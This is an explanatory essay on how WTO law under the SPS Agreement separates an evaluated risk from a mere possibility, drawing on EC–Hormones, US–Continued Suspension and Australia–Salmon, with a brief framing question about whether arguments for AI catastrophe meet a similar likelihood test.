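# Probability and mere possibility in WTO risk assessment after Australia–Salmon, and whether AI catastrophe arguments could meet the test

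## What must a country show before it restricts imports on health grounds?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, nearly all of them national governments, that have agreed on common rules for trade. Its *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS Agreement), in force since the WTO was founded on 1 January 1995, covers trade restrictions that a government defends as protection against pests, diseases or unsafe food. "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health, and "phytosanitary" to plant health. Under the agreement, a government may keep out foreign fruit, meat or fish only if a risk assessment supports the restriction, with one exception for cases of insufficient evidence.

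The treaty defines risk assessment in one sentence, which governments have litigated over since the 1990s. The best-known ruling, Australia–Salmon (1998), depended on the difference between finding that a disease might arrive and finding how likely it is to arrive.

### Genuine protection and disguised protection

From 1948 the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, allowed restrictions that a government needed in order to keep people, animals or plants alive and healthy. The government could not use them to discriminate unjustifiably between countries or to hide protectionism. The Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, aimed to lower other trade barriers, and governments worried that farmers who lost tariff protection would press for health rules instead. The WTO Secretariat explained in a May 1998 guide, reprinted in *International and Regional Trade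 Law* (Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2017), that a restriction not needed for health reasons can protect domestic producers very effectively, and that its technical complexity makes it hard for an exporter to challenge.

Political disputes, as well as farm lobbies, can lead to import barriers. Prévost (2023), in *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement*, describes how China put up customs barriers against Lithuanian food and farm products after Lithuania allowed a Taiwanese representative office to open in its capital. According to Prévost, the negotiators of the SPS Agreement turned to science because they saw it as a neutral test that every government could accept. A country may still be cautious, but it has to show the scientific basis for its restrictions.

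The purpose of a measure determines whether the SPS Agreement covers it. The agreement covers limits on pesticide residues in food and quarantine rules against pests and animal diseases. Car safety standards and rules on the shape of food cartons fall under the separate WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade. According to the Secretariat's guide, the SPS Agreement also does not cover animal welfare or most environmental protection.

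### The text

Under the basic obligation in Article 2.2, members may apply a health measure only to the extent necessary, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.1 makes this more concrete by requiring members to base their measures on "an assessment, as appropriate to the circumstances, of the risks".

In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), usually called EC–Hormones, the WTO's appeal tribunal, the Appellate Body, considered a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. It held that adjudicators should constantly read Articles 2.2 and 5.1 together. It also held that "based on" requires an objective relationship between the measure and the assessment, which must sufficiently support or reasonably warrant the measure. The Panel, which first heard the case, had required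 proof that European officials actually took an assessment into account when they adopted the ban, but the Appellate Body found no such requirement in the text. A country may therefore rely on an assessment that another government or an international organisation carried out.

Article 5.2 lists what assessors must take into account:

- available scientific evidence
- relevant processes and production methods
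- inspection, sampling and testing methods
- how common the pest or disease is, and whether areas free of it exist
- ecological and environmental conditions
- quarantine or other treatment

The Appellate Body did not treat this list as exhaustive. It added that the risk to be assessed includes risk "in human societies as they actually exist", not only risk measurable in a laboratory. If packing sheds sometimes skip a treatment that works perfectly in trials, assessors may take that into account.

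Annex A, paragraph 4 defines a risk assessment in two ways. For pests and diseases, assessors must evaluate the "likelihood of entry, establishment or spread" in the importing country, together with the potential biological and economic consequences. They must do this "according to" the measures that the country might apply, which means comparing the risk under different measures. For food, drink and animal feed, they must evaluate the "potential for adverse effects" on human or animal health from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms. This second definition does not require them to compare measures or evaluate economic consequences. The difference between "likelihood" and "potential" has mattered because the Appellate Body has read the first as probability and linked the second to possibility.

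As an exception, Article 5.7 lets a country act provisionally on the information it has where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient", but the country must then look for the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. In EC–Hormones, the European Communities did not invoke this article, but argued that a general precautionary principle should soften Articles 5.1 and 5.2. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that precaution is reflected in Article 5.7 and elsewhere in the treaty but does not override the duty to assess risk. It added that a panel weighing the evidence should remember that responsible governments commonly act prudently where the damage to health would be irreversible.

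### A fruit fly, in two steps

Suppose a country grows oranges and is free of a certain species of fruit fly. A trading partner that has the fly wants to sell it mangoes.

The country first assesses the risk. Its assessors estimate how often fly larvae survive in picked fruit, how many get past inspection, and how likely a fly that emerges in a market or on a rubbish heap is to find a host tree in the right season, breed and spread to the orchards. They also estimate what that spread would cost. Suppose they conclude (the figures are invented) that untreated mangoes would cause an outbreak about once in five years and cold-treated mangoes about once in two hundred, while a ban would prevent outbreaks from imported mangoes altogether.

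The second step is to choose the "appropriate level of protection", which the treaty defines as the level "deemed appropriate by the Member". A note adds that many governments call it the "acceptable level of risk". A government willing to accept one outbreak a century can insist on cold treatment but cannot ban the mangoes, because Article 5.6 rules out a measure if a significantly less restrictive one is reasonably available and would achieve the chosen level. A government that will accept no outbreaks may ban them on the same assessment. Norway made a similar argument as a third party in EC–Hormones, saying that one country may want close to zero deaths from a substance while another accepts one per million people a year, and that each may decide this for itself.

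A government's right to choose how much risk it accepts has limits. Under Article 5.5, it may not draw arbitrary distinctions between the levels of risk it accepts in different situations if these result in discrimination or a disguised trade restriction. Our orange-growing country would struggle to defend banning mangoes in the name of zero risk while admitting guavas that carry the same fly. The WTO Appellate Body called the right important but not "absolute or unqualified", and treated the duty to assess risk as a balance to it.

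The Appellate Body was also wary of separating risk assessment too sharply from the choice of a level of protection. The Panel in EC–Hormones had contrasted scientific "risk assessment" with political "risk management", and the Appellate Body objected that the treaty never uses the second term. The text still separates the two steps, since Annex A defines the assessment and the level of protection in different paragraphs. But a risk assessment need not be limited to laboratory science.

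A country that will accept no risk must still work out how large the risk is. Without this requirement, it could declare zero tolerance and ban whatever its farmers disliked, since nobody can prove that a product will never do harm. That is roughly the loophole the negotiators set out to close. The requirement faces two fair objections. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* argues that the Appellate Body's approach generally fits the treaty's text, but that some of its tests, including those on likelihood, seem to violate the right to choose a level of protection. Prévost makes the related complaint that science informs health regulation without determining it.

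### Who proves what, and to whom

A separate treaty, the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), sets the procedure for these cases. The complaining government must first request consultations. If these do not settle the dispute within 60 days, it can request a panel. The other side can delay the panel by one meeting but cannot block it alone. A panel normally has three people, and citizens of the disputing countries may not serve unless both sides agree.

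Few panellists have expertise in the science of a dispute, so Article 11.2 of the SPS Agreement says a panel "should seek advice from experts", whom it chooses in consultation with the parties. In EC–Hormones, the Panel chose five scientists, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food-standards body, appointed a technical expert. The panel's job is then to make an "objective assessment of the facts". The Appellate Body has said that a panel should neither redo the whole investigation nor defer totally to the national authority.

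The burden of proof falls first on the complaining government. The Panel in EC–Hormones had put it on the country that restricts trade, but the Appellate Body reversed that ruling as "bereft of basis". The complainant must make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence and argument that the panel would have to rule for it if the other side gave no effective answer. The defending country has to respond only after the complainant has done this. This order applies even where a country has departed from an international standard. Under Article 5.1, the mango exporter has to show that the required assessment is missing or falls short of the definition, but not that its mangoes are free of flies.

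Either party may appeal, but only on points of law, to an Appellate Body that should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. Findings of fact in principle stay with the panel, which has considerable room for error. In EC–Hormones the Panel took one scientist's risk estimate to cover all the oestrogens in treated meat, when he had meant only the small part added to promote growth. The Appellate Body acknowledged the mistake but excused it because the Panel had not deliberately disregarded the evidence or acted in bad faith.

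Once the member governments adopt a report, which they do unless all of them agree not to, it binds the parties to that dispute. The rules do not give it the same force in other disputes. Rulings "clarify" the treaties but "cannot add to or diminish" what members agreed, and the members can still decide for themselves how a treaty should be interpreted. In practice, adjudicators still rely heavily on earlier reports. The WTO Appellate Body corrected the Panel on the burden of proof largely by citing its own earlier ruling in a case about shirts and blouses. So Australia–Salmon formally bound only its parties, Australia and Canada, but later panels and lawyers have treated its account of likelihood as the starting point.

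### Appeals into the void

The WTO has had no working Appellate Body since 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments, arguing that the tribunal overstepped its mandate. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that members start filling the vacancies, and the United States again declined. According to the WTO's summary of that day's meeting, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States says the Appellate Body created new rights and obligations, and counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019.

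Panels still hear disputes, and members have brought 55 new cases since the Appellate Body's paralysis began, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). But members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and appeals stay pending because there is nobody to hear them. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, told reporters that such a case "goes into the void". The head of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 such appeals, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), and the WTO recorded four in the past year.

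Because the WTO's appeals tribunal has no members, a country that loses a quarantine case in late 2026 can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing. Many losing countries choose not to. Others have agreed in advance to send appeals between them to arbitrators under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which members including China, Brazil and the European Union set up in 2020. Members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final. With no tribunal to revise them, the readings of the law on risk assessment from the late 1990s and 2000s still stand.

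### Evaluated and merely conceivable

Almost any harm is conceivable. A fruit fly could cross an ocean in a crate of machine parts, but no government would ban machine parts for that reason. WTO adjudicators have repeatedly had to decide where the line falls between imagining a harm like this one and evaluating a risk, as a proper study of fruit flies in imported mangoes would. Export markets are at stake in these disputes, and each side's lawyers attack the other's science.

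The same question applies to arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, mass death or permanent loss of human control. Do they evaluate how likely the catastrophe is, or only establish that it could happen? Estimates of its likelihood differ enormously, and people who doubt the high ones often object that they just attach a number to something imaginable. WTO quarantine law does not govern AI, so applying its test there is an analogy without legal weight, but the test was designed for governments that fear a harm they have not yet suffered.

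## What makes a risk "ascertainable", and is possibility ever enough?

The WTO Appellate Body first had to distinguish a real risk from an imaginable one in EC–Hormones. The European ban on hormone-treated beef rested on directives of 1981 and 1988. It covered three hormones that occur naturally in the body (oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone) and three synthetic ones (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA). The European Communities argued that hormone residues in the meat could cause cancer. The United States and Canada complained, and a Panel ruled against the ban in August 1997. In January 1998 the Appellate Body also ruled against the ban but rejected much of the Panel's reasoning, including its account of what a risk is.

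### "Potential" and "probability"

For food, the SPS Agreement asks assessors to evaluate the "potential for adverse effects" on health. The Panel had interpreted this to mean that assessors should first identify any harmful effects of the hormones in meat, and then evaluate the "potential or probability" that these effects occur. The Appellate Body thought this two-step approach debatable but not substantially wrong, though it objected to the word "probability".

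The WTO Appellate Body consulted a dictionary, which defined "potential" as what is possible as opposed to actual, and "probability" as "degrees of likelihood" or a thing that people judge likely to happen. It concluded that "potential" relates to possibility, while "probability" implies a higher degree or threshold of possibility, and that the Panel had brought a quantitative element into the definition of risk by using the words as alternatives.

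The dictionary argument is weaker than it looks. "Probability" can mean a degree of likelihood, which could be as low as one in a billion, or something judged likely, and only the second meaning sets a threshold. The Appellate Body's worry was probably practical. A panel that starts by asking for a probability may end by asking a government to show that harm is probable, which the food definition does not require.

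So possibility can be enough for risks in food. A government need not show that people are likely to fall ill. Quarantine risk assessments face a stricter test because their definition uses the word "likelihood". Lukasz Gruszczynski, the legal scholar who wrote *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement*, accepts this reading of the text but calls the outcome strange. Both definitions can concern human or animal life, yet a country has more room to act against a chemical in beef than against a cattle disease. He doubts that the drafters clearly intended this.

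### Existence and size

If every harm that someone could imagine counted as "possible", the definition would exclude nothing. The WTO Appellate Body addressed this problem in one paragraph, where it considered what the Panel might have meant by "identifiable risk" and "scientifically identified risk", phrases the Panel had used repeatedly without defining them.

Read charitably, the Panel meant only that a risk must be ascertainable, so that a government can know or demonstrate that it exists. The Appellate Body accepted this, asking how a country could otherwise ever know that the risk exists. It also agreed with the Panel that theoretical uncertainty does not count. Science can never provide absolute certainty that a substance will never do harm, and the remaining doubt is "not the kind of risk" that Article 5.1 requires governments to assess. But in places the Panel seemed to want proof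 that the risk reached a certain size, and the Appellate Body found no basis in the treaty for any such minimum.

The rule concerns whether there is evidence of a risk, and leaves its size to the government's judgement. This is why even a tiny risk can meet the test if there is evidence for it, while a tiny theoretical chance of harm cannot.

Suppose that three million people eat a new food additive and none of them falls ill. If each person's true chance of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Scientists can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any risk above about one in a million. With thirty million people, that limit would fall to about one in ten million, but no number of people would lower it to zero, even for a food as familiar as bread. The remaining limit illustrates theoretical uncertainty. It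 depends on how many people scientists have observed, and is not evidence that the additive harms anyone.

Suppose a second additive causes tumours in rats, and more of them at higher doses. Toxicologists estimate from the rat studies that it might cause cancer in one human consumer in twenty million, which is lower than either ceiling for the first additive. This risk is ascertainable because the evidence connects the additive to a harm, so a government with little tolerance for cancer may restrict it. The government may not restrict the first additive, even though nobody can rule out that the first is more dangerous.

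So the Appellate Body's statements are consistent. A government needs evidence that a risk exists, and the impossibility of proving safety is not such evidence. Once the government has that evidence, the risk does not have to reach any minimum size.

### One woman in a million

At a meeting with the Panel in February 1997, Dr Lucier, one of its scientific advisers, roughly estimated that 110,000 of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe will get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of these cases, he said, are related to oestrogens that people take in from eggs, meat, plants and fungi. He estimated that one case would be due to meat from cattle fattened with oestrogens, provided that farmers used the hormones as prescribed.

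The Panel dismissed Dr Lucier's estimate in a footnote as a statistical range of 0 to 1 in a million and "not a scientifically identified risk". The European Communities objected that the Panel was in effect demanding a quantified risk. The Appellate Body did not demand one, nor did it treat Dr Lucier's figure as too small to matter. It calculated in a footnote that, if the estimate was realistic, up to 371 of the European Union's 371 million inhabitants in 1995 would get cancer. (Dr Lucier had spoken only of women, so about half that number would be more accurate.) A government could reasonably decide that this was too many.

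But the WTO Appellate Body gave the opinion little weight. Dr Lucier did not claim that his figure came from studies of hormone residues in meat that he had conducted or supervised. Other scientists had carried out such studies and reached the opposite conclusion, and the Appellate Body held that one divergent opinion was not enough to overturn them. Putting a number on the risk did not make up for the missing study, and the Appellate Body would presumably have taken more notice of a residue study that concluded in words that cancers were possible but very rare.

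This may seem a little harsh. The expert's years of work on the effects of oestrogens were relevant to oestrogens in beef, and his estimate was presumably not a guess. But he gave the Panel a conclusion without his reasoning, so nobody could check how he got from 110,000 cases to one.

### Cancer from hormones and cancer from this meat

The European Communities relied most heavily on 1987 monographs from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the World Health Organization's cancer research body, and on articles and opinions by individual scientists. These dealt with the potential of the hormones, or of whole categories of hormones, to cause cancer. The Appellate Body accepted that they were relevant and showed "a general risk of cancer", but found them not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand" because they did not cover residues in meat from cattle given the hormones to promote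 growth.

The requirement of specificity makes sense because people's bodies make some of these hormones and ordinary food contains them. The Panel observed that some natural products, such as eggs and broccoli, have higher levels of natural hormones than the residues in treated meat. Evidence that oestrogen can cause cancer therefore does not show whether the extra oestrogen in a steak from a treated animal causes cancer.

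There were also studies of treated meat, by a European scientific committee in 1982 and by an expert committee of two United Nations agencies in 1988 and 1989. Both committees concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. According to the Panel's scientific advisers, the United Nations experts had already taken the data behind the cancer monographs into account. The European Communities' general studies did find a danger, but the WTO Appellate Body agreed that neither those nor the specific studies of treated meat supported a ban.

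The evidence on MGA was even thinner. The European Communities argued that because MGA mimics progesterone, the monographs' evidence on progesterone also applied to MGA. But nobody had submitted a study showing how closely MGA resembles progesterone and its relatives, or what its residues do to people who eat the meat. The Appellate Body held that there was no risk assessment for MGA. It did not rule out arguing from a known danger to a similar one, but somebody has to show how similar they are. The European Communities had a fair grievance, because the United States and Canada said they had assessed MGA themselves but declined to hand over the material, saying it was confidential.

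### Farmers who ignore the instructions

The reassuring studies assumed good veterinary practice, meaning that farmers use the hormones as the authorities allow. The European Communities replied that some farmers would break these rules and that inspectors would have trouble catching them. The Panel refused to consider this argument because it saw the control of farmers as a "non-scientific" matter that belonged to the political management of risk.

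In EC–Hormones, the WTO Appellate Body called it a fundamental legal error to exclude in advance the risks that arise when farmers misuse hormones in cattle. The treaty lists inspection and testing among the factors to consider, and its purpose justifies examining risks to health whatever their immediate origin. The Appellate Body accepted "systematic, disciplined and objective enquiry and analysis" as scientific. But assessors have to consider the world "where people live and work and die", where farmers sometimes get the dose wrong. If they do, the Appellate Body said, the logical inference is that the hormones "may or may not be" safe.

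The European Communities won the argument that misuse could count, but still lost on misuse because they had not assessed the risk. The Appellate Body looked in the record for an evaluation of how large the risk was, given actual practice in the United States and Canada and actual controls at European borders. A European Parliament committee's inquiry into meat quality had led to a report in 1989, but nobody gave the Panel the studies behind it. One workshop at a 1995 scientific conference had dealt with detection and control, but only one of its papers treated the problem systematically, and that paper set out a theoretical framework without investigating what was happening on farms or at borders. The Appellate Body called that paper at best "the beginning of an assessment".

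This part of the ruling gives the clearest answer to whether possibility is ever enough. The Appellate Body agreed that farmers could misuse hormones and that misuse could make the meat unsafe. For food, an assessment only has to establish a possibility of this kind. But the treaty requires governments to evaluate the potential for harm, and the European Communities had only pointed to it. The Appellate Body added that assessors need to examine abuse only where such risks in fact arise.

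### When most scientists disagree

Dr Lucier's opinion failed because no study of meat supported it, not because he was in a minority. Under EC–Hormones, a risk assessment need not reach a single conclusion and may set out divergent views beside the mainstream one. The Appellate Body observed that governments usually follow the mainstream view. But it said equally responsible governments may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources", especially where a risk threatens life and people perceive it as a clear and imminent threat to public health.

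Sykes, whose work Gruszczynski cites, saw the danger in this. A government can always find a dissenting expert, so if any dissent is enough, the duty to assess risk becomes a minimal procedural hurdle. The tribunal had to say which dissenters count, and it did so when the hormones dispute returned to it.

After losing in 1998, the European Communities arranged for 17 new studies, and a scientific committee of the European Commission published opinions in 1999, 2000 and 2002. Based on this work, a 2003 directive kept a definitive ban on meat from cattle treated with oestradiol-17β, the main natural oestrogen, and a provisional ban for the other five hormones. The United States and Canada were not satisfied and kept the trade sanctions they had imposed in retaliation. The European Communities then challenged the sanctions at the WTO, which led to the Appellate Body's 2008 report in *United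 States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC – Hormones Dispute* (US–Continued Suspension).

The Panel in this case had consulted six scientists and compared their answers. On some points it followed the majority, and on others the view that seemed most specific and best argued. The Appellate Body held that a panel should not settle the science itself in this way. The WTO Appellate Body set out what a panel should ask instead:

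- On what scientific basis did the government act? This may be a minority view.
- Does that basis come from a qualified and respected source, and is it rigorous enough to count as legitimate science by the standards of the field?
- Is the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusions objective and coherent?
- Do the results "sufficiently warrant" the restriction?

A panel may ask scientists to help with each of these, but it should not ask whether they would have reached the same conclusion. For example, the European opinions claimed that oestradiol damages genes, so no dose can be considered safe. The Panel mostly considered whether scientists in general believed this. It should have started from the evidence the European committee relied on and asked whether a coherent argument led from that evidence to the conclusion.

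These questions partly answer Sykes's worry, because a dissenter now needs respectable evidence as well as qualifications. How much they help depends on how strictly a panel applies the word "legitimate". Dr Lucier would probably still have struggled because, although he was a qualified source, there was no argument linking his evidence to his estimate.

### "Could ever occur"

The European Communities also complained that the 2008 Panel had demanded numbers by asking its scientists "to what extent" the European opinions evaluated the "potential occurrence" of harm. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed with this reading and repeated that an assessment need not express risk in figures or establish a minimum level of risk. But it added, in a qualification missing from the 1998 report, that it found it difficult to understand a risk "devoid of any indication of potentiality". Assessors must identify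 the harm and evaluate the possibility that it might arise, and this evaluation separates an ascertainable risk from theoretical uncertainty.

Assessors do not need numbers, but they must give some indication of how the harm could come about. The Appellate Body made this slightly less clear by agreeing with Canada that examining potential means asking whether the effects "could ever occur". On its own, that phrase would cover every alleged risk, because science can never show that something could not ever occur. It makes sense only alongside the requirement for scientific evidence. One of the Panel's scientists, Dr Guttenplan, ran into the same difficulty. He said that if "potential" means possible, harm from the meat cannot be ruled out, though it is unlikely if farmers follow good practice. If they do not, he said, the potential may be significant.

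The Appellate Body still required specificity and drew on an example from Japan–Apples (2003), a dispute about a bacterial disease of fruit trees. Under the treaty, "risk of cancer" is not specific enough by itself, but "risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes" is, because it names a cause. The European Communities therefore had to evaluate whether eating meat with oestradiol residues could contribute to the harms they feared, but did not have to prove that it would.

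The ruling also made this requirement easier to satisfy than many readers of EC–Hormones had feared. The residues need only be one of several contributing factors, and assessors need not separate the residues' share from that of eggs or the body's own hormones. Assessors may extrapolate from laboratory animals and need not test a suspected poison on people, which the WTO Appellate Body said would be unethical.

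The European Communities again argued that the hormones could be misused, having failed with a similar argument in 1998 that had no experiments behind it. This time, the 2002 opinion cited studies that imitated careless use, such as wrong doses and implants in the wrong place. Levels of oestradiol and its breakdown products in the meat ranged from twice to several hundred times those in untreated animals. The Panel set this evidence aside as unnecessary to its decision. The Appellate Body found this was an error, because a panel must engage with such risks once a government has assessed them.

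### Does the test take away the right to choose?

Gruszczynski argues that requiring a risk to be ascertainable undermines each country's right to decide how much risk it will accept. Some of the risks that scientists now call hypothetical are presumably real but not yet verified, and a government that wants to protect its people from those cannot do so.

Suppose a sweetener causes kidney disease after thirty years but has been on sale for only five. Dozens of good but short studies have found no problem. A cautious government wants to ban the sweetener, but its assessors find no ascertainable risk, so under the 2008 ruling "no SPS measure can be taken". Article 5.7, the exception for insufficient evidence, would probably not help. Gruszczynski points out that it requires a shortage of evidence, so mere uncertainty about plentiful evidence is not enough. Here the objection is correct, and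 people will get kidney disease that a more permissive rule might have prevented.

The government has not clearly lost its right to choose a level of protection, because that right covers how much of a risk to accept, and the government has not shown that a risk exists. The WTO Appellate Body made a similar distinction in 2008. It said the chosen level of protection may affect what assessors study, for instance by requiring research that an international standard did not need, but must not affect their rigour or settle the result in advance.

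The more permissive rule would also reopen the loophole that the duty to assess risk was meant to close. The main safeguard left would be Article 5.5, but a breach of it is hard to prove. The complaining country must show that the other country applies different levels of protection in comparable situations, that the differences are arbitrary or unjustifiable, and that they lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

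Gruszczynski's complaint about specificity is stronger. Following Sykes, he asks how anyone could specifically assess a harm that affects one person in a million. On Dr Lucier's figures, a trial would need about 1.5 trillion women in each group to detect a rise from 110,000 cancers per million women to 110,001 at the usual standards of statistical confidence. If the treaty required direct evidence of the effect in people, WTO members could not in practice use their freedom to refuse a one-in-a-million risk.

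But Gruszczynski was writing in 2006, and two years later the Appellate Body accepted extrapolation from animals and dropped any need to isolate the meat's contribution. This removes much of the difficulty. An estimate like Dr Lucier's could now be specific enough if its author explained how the dose in the meat relates to the tumours in laboratory animals, and how those tumours relate to the risk to consumers.

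The 2008 ruling did less to answer another of his points. There is no minimum size of risk, but a restriction must still bear a rational relationship to the evidence. In Japan–Apples the Panel found strict controls disproportionate to a risk it regarded as negligible, and the Appellate Body upheld that finding. One of the scientists in the case defined "negligible" as a likelihood between zero and one in a million, the same range that the earlier Panel had given to Dr Lucier's estimate. A risk may thus be large enough to assess but too small to justify a ban. This seems in effect to set a minimum size, which is hard to reconcile with a country's right to accept no risk.

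Hazards that are new and barely studied remain difficult. Alexia Herwig, in *Whither Science in WTO Dispute Settlement?* (2008), argues that a deterministic view of risk suits novel technologies badly because there is little background knowledge about them. She criticizes EC–Biotech, a 2006 Panel report on genetically modified crops. Six European governments had restricted crops that European scientific committees considered safe, saying the results did not convince them. The Panel found the evidence sufficient for a proper assessment in every case, so Article 5.7 did not protect the restrictions.

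Vecchione, in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?* (2012), finds something close to a paradox in Article 5.7, because a government that relies on it must produce legal evidence that sufficient scientific evidence does not exist. She notes that no government had ever won by invoking precaution, but she sees an opening in US–Continued Suspension. There the Appellate Body did not fault the European Communities but could not determine whether their assessments showed that the evidence on the five provisionally banned hormones was insufficient. Mercurio and Shao go further, arguing that the ruling's approach could apply to all uses of Article 5.7 and would give regulators more deference.

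The record of defeats is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of Vecchione's three examples involved a government facing a hazard that hardly anyone had researched. The European Communities invoked precaution in all three. In EC–Hormones and EC–Biotech, scientists had already assessed most of the products and found them safe, and the third case ended without a clear answer.

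## What did Australia–Salmon decide about likelihood?

The hormones disputes were about cancer in people who ate treated beef, and for harm from food the treaty requires only an evaluation of the "potential" for harm. Australia–Salmon was the first quarantine dispute to reach the Appellate Body, so it was the first in which that body applied the definition that uses the word "likelihood". Australia feared that diseases in imported Canadian salmon would spread to its own trout and salmon. Nobody claimed that the fish would make Australians ill.

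The Panel issued its report, the WTO's *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (1998), in June 1998, and the Appellate Body issued a WTO report with the same title (1998) in October. Both ruled against Australia, but for different reasons.

### Trout first, salmon farms later

Australia placed no restrictions on salmon products until 1975, when Quarantine Proclamation 86A banned imports of dead salmon and trout unless they had first been treated in a way officials thought likely to keep out disease. Officials admitted canned salmon and salmon heated to at least 35°C for seven hours, as rules from 1988 required. They kept out fresh, chilled and frozen salmon. Canada exported about 66,000 tons of salmon in 1996, and 77% of it was fresh or frozen.

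According to the WTO Panel, the ban at first mainly protected the trout that Australians fished for sport, because the country had no commercial salmon farms. Tasmanian farmers began commercial production in 1986–87 with about 20 tons, and by 1994–95 Australia was producing about 6,200 tons a year. So by the time Canada complained, the ban also shielded a young industry from foreign competitors. The fear of disease may still have been sincere, but outsiders can't easily tell which motive kept the ban in place, which is why the treaty's test applies to the risk assessment rather than the motive.

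### The same evidence and opposite advice

The argument about likelihood concerned only adult wild Pacific salmon caught in the ocean, which made up 58% of Canada's exports of uncooked salmon. Australia had agreed to write an analysis of the risks after talks with Canada in 1994, and it began with these fish. It gave the Panel no assessment for the rest, such as farmed Atlantic salmon, and did not appeal when the Panel ruled against it on those fish.

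In a draft analysis published in May 1995, the Australian Quarantine and Inspection Service observed that there was a large trade in salmon within and between continents, but no evidence that fish sold as food had spread disease. It described the chain of events that would have to occur before an imported fish could start an outbreak. If one event in the chain is extremely unlikely, or several are fairly unlikely, the whole chain is very unlikely.

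The arithmetic is simple, although the draft did not contain it. Suppose that importers bring in 3,000 tons a year, which is what the draft's authors expected, as one million fish of three kilograms each. Suppose also (these figures are invented) that:

- one fish in a hundred carries a disease
- the disease survives gutting, freezing and transport in one in a hundred of those fish
- scraps from one in a hundred of the fish that are still infectious end up in a river or near a fish farm
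- one in a hundred of those exposures starts a lasting outbreak

Each fish then has a chance of 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 100 million, of causing an outbreak. A million fish a year would cause about one outbreak a century.

The draft report concluded qualitatively that the risk was too small to justify the ban, and recommended that Australia admit headless, gutted salmon under certain conditions. After public consultation, a revised draft in May 1996 listed options without recommending any. The Final Report of December 1996 recommended keeping the ban, and the quarantine service accepted this recommendation on 13 December.

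The Final Report raised concerns about 24 diseases. It said that up to 20 disease agents not found in Australia might be present in Pacific salmon. It rated the probability that a disease would establish itself as low, but said that Australia would almost certainly never get rid of one that did, and that such a disease could ruin fish farms and sport fishing. It also said that countries wanting to export fresh salmon would be expected to provide better evidence "to support assertions of safety". Dr Rodgers, a fish-disease specialist who advised the Panel, said that both reports largely interpreted the same data.

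### Three requirements

The Panel treated the heat-treatment rule as the measure in dispute and found that the Final Report did not support it. The WTO Appellate Body reversed this finding because it thought the measure was the ban on fresh, chilled and frozen fish. This left undecided whether the ban rested on a risk assessment, so the Appellate Body decided that itself, using the Panel's findings of fact. It refused to assume, as the Panel had, that the Final Report was a proper risk assessment.

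It broke the treaty's definition into three requirements. An assessment of this kind must:

1. identify the diseases that the country wants to keep out, and the biological and economic consequences they could have
2. evaluate the likelihood that these diseases will enter, establish themselves or spread, and of those consequences
3. evaluate that likelihood according to the measures that the country might apply

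The Panel had used the same three requirements. Australia met the first, since the Final Report named the diseases and described the damage they could do. The Panel also agreed with Canada that assessors must consider each disease separately, because a bacterium and a parasite may differ in how well they survive freezing and which hosts they need. It added that a good assessment of one disease might be enough if that disease alone could support the whole measure. Australia might therefore have needed a sound evaluation of only one of the 24 diseases, provided that disease was serious enough and likely enough to justify the ban.

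### From "likelihood" to "probability"

The treaty does not define "likelihood", so the WTO Appellate Body used the *Concise Oxford Dictionary*, which defines it as "probability". It also relied on the Office international des épizooties (OIE), an intergovernmental animal-health body, because Article 5.1 requires assessors to take into account the techniques of the relevant international organisations. The OIE's code for fish and other aquatic animals defines risk as the probability of an adverse event, such as an outbreak, together with its magnitude. Its guidelines list the probabilities to consider, from the chance that a disease is present in the waters where the fish lived to the chance that it reaches a susceptible animal in a large enough dose.

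In paragraph 123 of its report, the Appellate Body concluded that it is "not sufficient" for assessors of disease risk to find that a disease might enter a country and cause damage. They must evaluate how probable this is.

The European Communities, a third party in the case, argued that both of the treaty's definitions can concern human or animal health, so the drafters cannot have wanted a higher level of probability for one than for the other. The Appellate Body rejected this argument in footnote 69. The food definition requires only an evaluation of the "potential" for harm, and the Appellate Body saw no reason to play down a difference in wording within a single paragraph. The stricter definition therefore applies only to pests and diseases. It applied to the salmon imports because the feared harm was disease in Australian fish, not poisoning of people who ate the salmon.

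### Why "some" evaluation was not enough

The Panel accepted that assessors must evaluate likelihood, but repeatedly suggested that "some" evaluation was enough. The WTO Appellate Body called this hesitation unfortunate. Annex A requires "the evaluation of the likelihood", not just some evaluation.

The word "some" mattered because the Panel had used it to excuse large gaps. To show that the Final Report addressed probability, the Panel quoted the executive summary, the general conclusions and the discussions of two of the 24 diseases. The Final Report judged it very unlikely that the parasite *Parvicapsula* would establish itself, partly because the large trade in uncooked salmon had not spread it beyond the Pacific rim of North America. It also said that *Aeromonas salmonicida*, the bacterium that causes furunculosis, would be unlikely to spread to Australian fish if, as it suggested, few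 ocean-caught salmon carried much of it. But it added that factories continually discharging untreated waste might be a more significant danger, and the quoted passage does not estimate how likely that is.

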